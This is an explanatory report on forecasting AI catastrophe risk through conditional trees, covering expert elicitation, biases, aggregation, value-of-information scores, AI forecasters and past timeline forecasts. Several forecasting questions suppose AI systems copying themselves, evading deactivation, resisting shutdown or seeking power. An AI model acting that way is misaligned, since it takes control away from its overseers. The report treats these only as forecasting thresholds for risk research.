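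**Cooke's method** changes the weights of the experts' answers without changing the answers themselves. The experts also give ranges for test questions in their field whose answers the organiser knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should. If the expert who said 30% gets 60% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the group's estimate is 18.6%. If the expert who said 0.1% gets the 60% instead, it is 3.6%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the weights on questions that had not been used to calculate them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies.

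This is the best statistical evidence for any of the four, but it only covers questions that resemble the test questions. A good test for P(U | c) is hard to write because no one has a set of past AI catastrophes and near misses to ask about. An expert who is excellent at estimating next year's benchmark scores could be poor at judging what would follow from them. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on how best to get conditional forecasts from people, and the studies above don't fill that gap.

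### Three common errors

People often mistake P(A | B) for P(B | A). Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, described a patient who had a 1% chance of breast cancer before testing positive. The test detects 79% of cancers and gives a false positive in about 10% of patients without cancer, so the chance that the patient has cancer is about 8%. In an informal sample, about 95 out of 100 doctors estimated it at around 75%, which is close to the 79% chance of a positive result if the patient has cancer.

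It is easy to make the same mistake with a capability threshold. Suppose that 95% of the AI catastrophes someone can imagine involve a system that can hack into secure networks, so P(c | U) is 95%. If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 1% and such a system has a 50% chance of existing, then P(U | c) is 95% × 1% / 50%, or 1.9%. Using counts instead of percentages can help. In *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people solved 16% of such problems when the figures were percentages and 46% when they were counts of cases. An interviewer could therefore ask how many of 1,000 futures in which the threshold is reached would end in catastrophe.

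Detailed stories also seem more likely than they are. *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 survey of 115 professionals at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. Their typical answer was higher, at 0.47%, although adding the invasion can only make the whole story less likely. Das draws on the same psychologists' work to explain that experts answer conditional questions by running a mental simulation and treating an outcome as more probable when they reach it more easily. The invasion gives a reason for the diplomatic break, which makes the break easier to imagine.

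Conditional tree interviews encourage the conjunction fallacy because they ask people to describe each node in detail. The risk is greatest for nodes that join several conditions with AND. McCaslin and colleagues attribute the incoherent answers in their survey to the same error, where forecasters rated "the node happens and AI causes extinction" as more probable than "AI causes extinction".

People can also struggle to tell very small probabilities apart. In *Making low probabilities useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people about a chemical plant with a yearly chance of a fatal accident of one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. People who saw only one figure judged the plant about equally risky whichever figure it was. They could tell the risks apart only when they also had fairly detailed descriptions of other risks for comparison. Many sceptics' estimates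 of extinction risk are well below 1%. Someone who feels that the risk is tiny could write 0.1% or 0.01% without meaning anything different, yet the choice changes a node's relative risk by a factor of ten if P(U | c) stays the same. Showing comparison risks beside the answer box would probably help, though the experiment tested how people react to small probabilities rather than how they produce them.

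### Combining the answers

The group's probability depends heavily on how the individual estimates are combined, even when each one is sensible. The three usual choices are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n forecasters, and converting the result back into a probability. This table shows the results of all three methods for the five invented estimates of P(U | c) and for two variations.

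| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 30% | 7.1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| The same, with 60% in place of 30% | 13.1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| The same, with 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 7.1% | 1% | 0.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean of odds is much less sensitive to that estimate but very sensitive to the lowest one, and a single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero. This sensitivity to low estimates is a serious weakness when estimating the probability of extinction, because people are bad at distinguishing between tiny probabilities. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

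Some evidence favours working with odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. A method that averages the logarithms of the odds and then moves the result further from 50% beat several common alternatives. This result is weak guidance here because those events were far more probable than most people think extinction is. McCaslin and colleagues generally use the mean. For their measure of how informative a question is, one reason they give is that a single outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population.

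Medians can also break the law of total probability. In this invented example, three forecasters each give a 50% chance that an AI system passes a hacking test. A thinks a pass would alert defenders in time, B thinks it would show that attackers are ahead, and C thinks it would make no difference.

| | Harm if a system passes | Harm if none passes | Baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 6% |
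| B | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Mean | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Each forecaster is coherent, but the medians put the risk at 2% whatever happens in the test and at 6% overall, which is impossible.

The means agree here only because everyone gave the test the same chance. Suppose instead that D gives a node a 10% chance of happening and E gives it 90%. D puts the risk of harm at 40% if the event happens, E puts it at 4%, and both put it at 1% if the event doesn't happen. Their baselines are 4.9% and 3.7%, which average 4.3%. Averaging each kind of answer separately gives a 50% chance of the event, a 22% risk if it happens and a 1% risk if it doesn't. Those figures imply a baseline of 11.5%, higher than either forecaster's. This happens because D, who thinks the event would be very dangerous, also thinks it is unlikely.

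Something similar probably affected the sixteen-scenario survey, since McCaslin and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities and the risks within each scenario separately before multiplying them. The eight estimates from 2023 averaged 0.25%, for a total of 2 percentage points, and the two increases brought the total to 5.5. Divided among the seven remaining people, that is an average of at most 0.8%, even if the person who dropped out had said zero. The group figure of 0.94% is therefore higher than the average of what its members believed.

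A better method is to average the probabilities of whole branches and then calculate the conditional probability. D and E put the chance that both the node and the harm happen at 4% and 3.6%, which average 3.8%. Dividing this by the node's average probability of 50% gives 7.6% for P(U | c), and the baseline stays at 4.3%. If the node happens, this method gives E nine times as much weight as D, which is reasonable because E expected the node to happen and D didn't.

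### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

AI systems have improved very quickly at forecasting. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024 and to which it regularly adds yes-or-no questions about future events. Half the questions come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as inflation or protest counts. In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did only about as well as a survey of the public (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

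In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The paper projected that models would catch up in November 2026, but it happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

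The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison depends on estimates of how hard the later questions were. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

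Other comparisons also suggest that AI systems and top human forecasters perform at a similar level. Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July) that the best AI systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale on which top professionals score 36. The estimate extends an earlier trend and adds an allowance for specialised software. AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first, while it was still running, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

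Some of this success may depend on market prices, and most nodes in an AI risk tree have no actively traded market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for questions from prediction platforms, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 harder questions. Combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so its forecasts contained some information that traders had missed.

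### AI forecasters on conditional questions

AI systems that match human forecasters on ordinary questions may not match them on conditional ones. Alexander spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, and reports in Astral Codex Ten that they had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand conditions. The staff expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average smart person. The institute was preparing a benchmark to measure performance on these questions. This account is second-hand and gives no scores, so it supports caution about AI-generated conditional probabilities but not an estimate of how far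 off they are.

In the first version of ForecastBench, half of the 1,000 questions for AI systems paired two events and asked for the probability of each of the four yes-or-no combinations, which is enough to calculate any conditional probability between them. Karger and colleagues left these pairs out of the human survey because superforecasters' time was expensive, so there were no human forecasts to compare with the AI systems' answers.

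Attempts to make models reason in steps have had mixed results. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts on models such as GPT-4o and o1. One prompt, written by a superforecaster and based on conditional odds ratios, made the forecasts significantly less accurate. But when Bosse and colleagues had newer systems split questions into parts, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The results could differ because of the models or the method, and neither experiment scored the conditional probabilities.

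Models also still give answers that contradict each other. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 about groups of related events. Its probabilities often broke rules that a tree depends on. For example, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely than a special case of it. They then trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the questions in a group and adjust the answers together. This cut the violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

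Consistency alone improved the score much less. Using a formula to move the answers to a nearby consistent set improved it by only 2.8%, and an untrained model that reconciled the answers perfectly made it 4% worse. Likewise, people who revise their answers after a survey's coherence check may become consistent without becoming more accurate, because they may change the wrong number. Yuan and colleagues didn't test conditional questions, though a tree-builder could apply their method to a tree's branches, which are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

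Researchers can use simulated worlds to score conditional forecasts without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over hundreds of turns. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast later events. The researchers could then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and continue playing. This tests whether forecasters can predict the effect of an action, as a government considering a pause would want them to.

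All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered game better when told about the change, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062. But in a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when it had to account for the switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A meaningless condition left its score almost unchanged, so the conditional wording alone didn't cause the decline. These trials covered only two kinds of change, and Lee and colleagues call them demonstrations.

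The game also showed a problem with forecasting rare disasters. For each civilisation's treasury, a model gave a figure with an estimated 10% chance of being too high. At the longest ranges, 180 to 210 turns ahead, the figure was too high about half the time.

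## Measuring how much a threshold would tell us

A forecaster with coherent probabilities for twenty nodes can use the value of information (VOI) to decide which ones to watch. A node's VOI is the average size of the change in the forecaster's belief about the ultimate question, U, over the node's two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. VOI takes account of both relative risk and likelihood. Ranking nodes by relative risk alone would favour alarming events that almost certainly won't happen, while ranking them by likelihood alone would favour events that everyone expects and that would change nobody's mind.

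### The formulas

McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change in belief with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves from q to p, it is:

D(p ‖ q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero if the probability stays where it was, and positive whether it rises or falls. For a node c:

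VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. VOI is how much they would expect their score on U to improve if they first learned the answer to c. With base-2 logarithms, VOI is measured in bits.

The most informative node possible would settle U for certain. Its VOI equals the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with:

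H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

The percent of maximum (POM) is the VOI of a node as a share of this:

POM = VOI / H(U)

A POM of 5% means the forecaster expects the answer to remove a twentieth of their uncertainty about U. The base of the logarithm cancels out, so it doesn't affect the POM.

Dividing by the entropy matters most when P(U) is tiny. A 25% forecast of the harm has an entropy of 0.81 bits, about 70 times the 0.011 bits of a 0.1% forecast. VOI can't exceed the entropy, so without the division, every node would look almost worthless to someone at 0.1%, even one that would change their mind completely.

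Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used the same measures in a companion project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose a logarithmic version because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often seems more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The divergence alone is about nine times larger for the second change, but dividing it by the entropy reverses the order, giving 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second.

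### One forecaster's answers in full

The superforecaster from the previous section who gave a 0.5% chance to people losing control of their affairs to AI systems is a good test of the formulas. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, rising to 10% if the node happened. The law of total probability gives the risk if it doesn't happen:

P(U | not c) = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995 = 0.0005025, or about 0.05%

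The divergence if the answer is yes is:

0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.999) = 0.6644 − 0.1355 = 0.5289 bits

The divergence if the answer is no is:

0.0005025 × log₂(0.0005025 / 0.001) + 0.9994975 × log₂(0.9994975 / 0.999) = 0.000219 bits

Weighting each by its probability gives the VOI:

0.005 × 0.5289 + 0.995 × 0.000219 = 0.002862 bits

The entropy of a 0.1% risk is 0.011408 bits, so the POM is 0.002862 / 0.011408, or about 25%.

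About 92% of this VOI comes from a yes answer, which the forecaster gives a one-in-200 chance. A no would halve their estimate of the risk, but that adds little to the VOI because the estimate is already tiny. A yes would raise the estimate to 10%, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it would leave them much less certain than before. Describing POM as uncertainty removed is therefore correct only on average over both answers.

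The result is very sensitive to the 10%. If the same person had said 1%, the POM would have been 0.9%.

An invented node with a 50% chance of happening might move the same forecaster's estimate to 0.12% after a yes and 0.08% after a no. Its POM is about 0.25%, a hundredth of the first node's, although the forecaster considers it a hundred times more likely to happen. If the answer wouldn't change the estimate, VOI is zero. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant in its own data who saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not that happened.

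A node with a high POM can have a low VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but would raise it to 28% if AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. This person thinks that condition is 35% likely. That node's VOI is 0.015 bits, five times the outlying superforecaster's, but its POM is only 2.1%. POM is useful for comparing nodes for one person, or for comparing people who start from very different estimates, but it doesn't measure how much the answer should matter to everyone else.

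### What the forecasters found informative

McCaslin and colleagues used POM to compare questions from their expert interviews against ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eight superforecasters rated the interview questions, and seven of them rated most of the platform questions in a follow-up. For 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but not statistically significantly so (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored above every platform question. Two of the platform questions, on whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI could make a feature film to order, scored 0.00%.

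This comparison favours the interviews in two ways. People on forecasting sites choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves, and nobody had asked them for clues about extinction. Most of the interview questions had also been filtered for informativeness, partly by the same superforecasters, while the researchers chose the platform questions largely for popularity. A fairer test would have compared the popular questions with a random sample of all 75 interview questions. The filter may not have helped much for 2030, though, because the quick ratings it relied on hardly predicted the later ones.

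The table lists the five nodes with the highest average POM for each group. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%. Only four to six experts rated each node.

| Node and deadline | Superforecasters' POM | Their relative risk | Experts' POM | Their relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
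| People lose control of their affairs to AI systems (2030) | 3.55% | 13 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system (2050) | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| Experts judge extinction-level viruses feasible (2030) | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
| No aligned, generally capable AI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
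| High AI investment, with little progress or political attention on safety (2070) | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| An AI system matches graduate students in a general test (2040) | 0.14% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 1.4 |

Ranking nodes by relative risk alone would have missed the experts' top node, because a yes would raise their estimates by only half on average. It ranked first because they thought a yes was almost as likely as not, and a no would lower their estimates. The two groups may also have read this node differently. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of an aligned general AI by 2070 as a sign that there would be no general AI of any kind, which would explain why a yes slightly lowered their estimates.

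Nodes about capabilities alone scored low among the superforecasters: 0.14% for the general test, 0.26% for AI systems doing the jobs of top executives (or a recovery in research productivity), and 0.02% for AI systems buying goods on their own. The superforecasters generally learned more from nodes about actual harm. The experts cared about harm too, but also about whether AI systems were aligned. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that if governments mainly monitor signals such as new capabilities and investment, they might be overvaluing them. The evidence for this is thin, and one of the superforecasters' top five nodes is about revenue.

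The experts also expected to learn much more from later nodes than from those due by 2030, with an average POM of 5.9% against 0.63% (p = .043). That result held when the researchers removed any single question or respondent. The superforecasters showed no clear difference, with averages of 1.5% and 1.2%. The experts, who were the most worried about AI, therefore expected to learn little from any of the 2030 events in the survey.

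### How far to trust the ranking

One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' top score for 2030, an average POM of 3.55%. That person's POM of 25% contributes about 3.1 percentage points to the average, and the other seven respondents average about 0.5%. The average relative risk of 13 also comes mostly from one person, who multiplied the risk by 100. The others multiplied it by about 1 on average; three didn't change their estimates and one lowered theirs. No coherent forecaster could hold both the average relative risk of 13 and the average 16% chance for the node, because a 16% chance limits the relative risk to about 6.

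The respondent behind that top 2030 score didn't hold the opinion steadily. In the one-minute round, their answers to the identically worded question about people losing control of their affairs gave a POM of only 1.8%. Their POM for the virus node fell from 43% in that round to 1.2% later, though the virus question was still incomplete the first time. The million-deaths node also ranks first among the later questions because of one person's answers, but its average was steadier, at 6.8% in the one-minute round and 6.3% later.

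The statistical tests found no significant difference between any two questions. After a correction for the number of comparisons, every p-value for the superforecasters was 1. The lowest p-value for the experts was 0.638, for the comparison between their highest- and lowest-scoring later questions. So the data can't show that the node ranked first is more informative than the one ranked fifth, or even last.

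Other ranking methods put different nodes first. McCaslin and colleagues also converted each person's scores to a common scale, so that extreme answers from one person wouldn't dominate. The virus node then ranks first for 2030, even though nobody's POM for it exceeded 5.2%. They also drew repeated random samples from the answers and counted how often each node ranked above the others. Among the later questions, the power-seeking node ranked higher in 87% of its comparisons and the million-deaths node in 67%. Until more people have rated both, a node that several people find moderately informative is probably a safer choice than one a single person finds decisive.

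The broader comparison with platform questions is less sensitive to any single node. Leaving out the top 2030 node reduces the average POM of the interview questions by about a third, but they remain several times as informative as the platform questions. Leaving out the million-deaths node cuts the average in the later comparison by about 60%, so that comparison depends more on one node.

The instability comes partly from the small sample and partly from VOI combining two probabilities that people find hard to judge. Neither probability was very stable between the one-minute and 20-minute rounds. The superforecasters' answers had a correlation of 0.37 for the chance of each 2030 node and 0.2 for the risk of extinction after it. McCaslin and colleagues present the rankings as a demonstration of the method and warn against giving them much weight.

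### Events that would reduce a disagreement

A node can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much disagreement a node is expected to remove. It starts from the disagreement between two people's probabilities, a and b:

G(a, b) = D(a ‖ b) + D(b ‖ a)

The first term is what the second person would gain, in expected logarithmic score, by adopting the first person's view if the first person were right. The second term is the reverse. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect after the answer:

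VOD = G(now) − [P(c) × G(if yes) + P(not c) × G(if no)]

The two people may also disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. Dividing VOD by their current disagreement gives a percentage of the maximum, as with POM.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think the risk would be 90% if AI caused an extraordinary economic boom by 2030, and below 1% otherwise. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Because they differ mainly on whether the boom will happen, finding out would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

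VOD can also be negative. In the previous section, forecasters A and B both put the baseline risk at 6%, but if a system passed a hacking test, A would lower that estimate to 2% and B would raise it to 10%. Both would find the test informative, but they agree now and would disagree after either result.

### An attempt to bring the two sides together

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would narrow the gap in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the report came out in 2024. The participants were eleven sceptics of AI risk (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions also took part,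 so the two projects are not independent evidence about what sceptics think.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun taking the risk more seriously.

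Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for informative events. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for more careful forecasts, of about an hour each, on four. Nearly all the questions had a 2030 deadline.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between sceptics and concerned participants was about a capability threshold. It asked whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. Concerned participants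 gave the finding a median chance of 25% and would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without it.

Even so, the expected effect was small. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median concerned participant's would be 25%, and the two sides would still be far apart on what to do.

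The METR node was one of the few that were fairly informative to both groups, with a median POM of 1.35% for the concerned group and 0.90% for the sceptics. The concerned group's top node for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe (2.43%). The sceptics' top node was whether the median superforecaster from an earlier tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more (1.15%). Each side would find it most informative if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would mean that surprising evidence had appeared. These nodes are poor guides to what to monitor because they don't identify that evidence.

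Six nodes had no value to the median person in either group. They included US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year and a law requiring developers to test AI systems before deployment. Concerned participants thought the law was 80% likely, but its passage wouldn't change their estimate. Some of these results may be due to poor wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals. But a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero, partly because participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

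One node was a pause, in which countries enforced an international halt to AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if this happened and about 22% if it didn't. The median sceptic would go from 0.10% to 0.09%. Participants mostly seem to have considered everything a pause would imply about the world, and a world that could agree on one would probably be more careful in other ways too, so these figures don't measure how much the pause itself would reduce the risk. Both groups thought a pause unlikely, at 5% and 3%, so its POM was only 0.27% for the concerned group and zero for the sceptics.

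Rosenberg and colleagues separately list "red flags", events that would greatly increase someone's estimate, however unlikely the events are. One is a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but sceptics thought it had only about a 0.25% chance of happening, and its median POM was 0.01%. The interview study's node about a million deaths, a similar event with a later deadline, had a mean POM of 6.34%. The two studies' scores aren't comparable, because much of the difference could come from using a median in one and a mean in the other.

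The concerned group's answers about these incidents also changed direction. In the ten-minute version, the median participant would go up to 37% if the incidents happened. In the longer version, the median was 17%, below where the group had started. The extra time for thought or differences between the two versions of the question may explain this. Either way, a VOI score based on ten minutes' thought may rest on a change in the wrong direction, and readers can't tell this from the score because the divergence is positive for both rises and falls.

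### Why so much of the gap would remain

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several explanations. Events up to 2030 may reveal little about the rest of the century, or the participants may have missed the best questions. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to move, because someone at 0.1% can't coherently assign more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%.

The two sides may also have pictured the same event differently. When asked about an AI system that resists being shut down, a worried person could imagine one that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic could imagine something harmless that technically meets the criteria. Better criteria would help. The project also asked about only one event at a time, so it can't show how much closer the two sides would be after several surprises.

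Individuals found some questions more useful than the group figures suggest. If each person learned only the answer to their own most informative question, the median POM would be 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than 30 rough scores tends to be one inflated by error.

The concerned group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They differed over what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very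 bad within the next thousand years. Because both groups already expect AI to reach a broad capability threshold, reaching it would leave much of their disagreement about this century's risk unsettled.

VOI and VOD also don't account for when the answer arrives. A node would have the same POM whether its answer came twenty years or one day before the harm, provided that it changed the forecaster's belief by the same amount. The superforecasters' highest-scoring node can't resolve "yes" until AI systems have killed a million people. The only node certain to score 100% is the ultimate question itself, and a "yes" to that would come too late to act on.

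## How forecasts of when thresholds would be reached have turned out

A node's usefulness depends partly on when its threshold is reached, and these dates are the easiest estimates in a tree to check. Most AI forecasts with known outcomes put progress later than it came, some by decades. Exceptions include a large survey whose respondents predicted most of 2025's test scores fairly well.

### The 2022 tournament

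In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

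| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters, 2022 | Domain experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

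The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, but there was no good evidence that it beat the rule either.

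The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone building a tree who picks forecasters for their record on dates therefore has no evidence yet that they will also be better at estimating the harm that follows.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. One question covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. A reader's comment on that post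 makes the jump look smaller. GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, and although no earlier model had solved more than one, the top four had solved three different problems between them.

Another LEAP question used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new Anthropic model doubled the record before the survey closed, which was nearly all the growth that experts expected for the rest of the year.

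Forecasters also underestimated AI systems at forecasting. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the site's summer tournament. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that an AI system won in September and that others came second and fifth. Luck plays a large part in a tournament of about fifty questions, so this result alone is weak evidence about whether the 15% was a bad estimate. People who extended the trend had expected AI systems to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

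The largest surprises were in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. That summer, top forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving one within the year, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down, along with a version that a computer can check (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, according to Quanta Magazine (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

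The event given a 5% chance had already happened when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Two groups of specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to the Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

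Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were later still. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and had moved only to 2035 just before the proof. Some of the individual forecasts were probably out of date, because many users don't update theirs. But the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks before the announcement. A few people did expect a proof this soon, including one who won an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that it would appear by the end of 2026. With so many people making predictions, somebody was likely to be right, so these successes don't identify a better forecasting method.

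Predictions about AI's effect on AI research had mixed results. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before. The gap is uncertain, because AI probably caused most but not all of that increase, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3. The researcher known as Davidad guessed that AI would "probably" have closed the loop of improving its own algorithms by December 2026, according to the collection *2025 in AI predictions*. That looks premature, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers, but the guess included no criteria for judging it.

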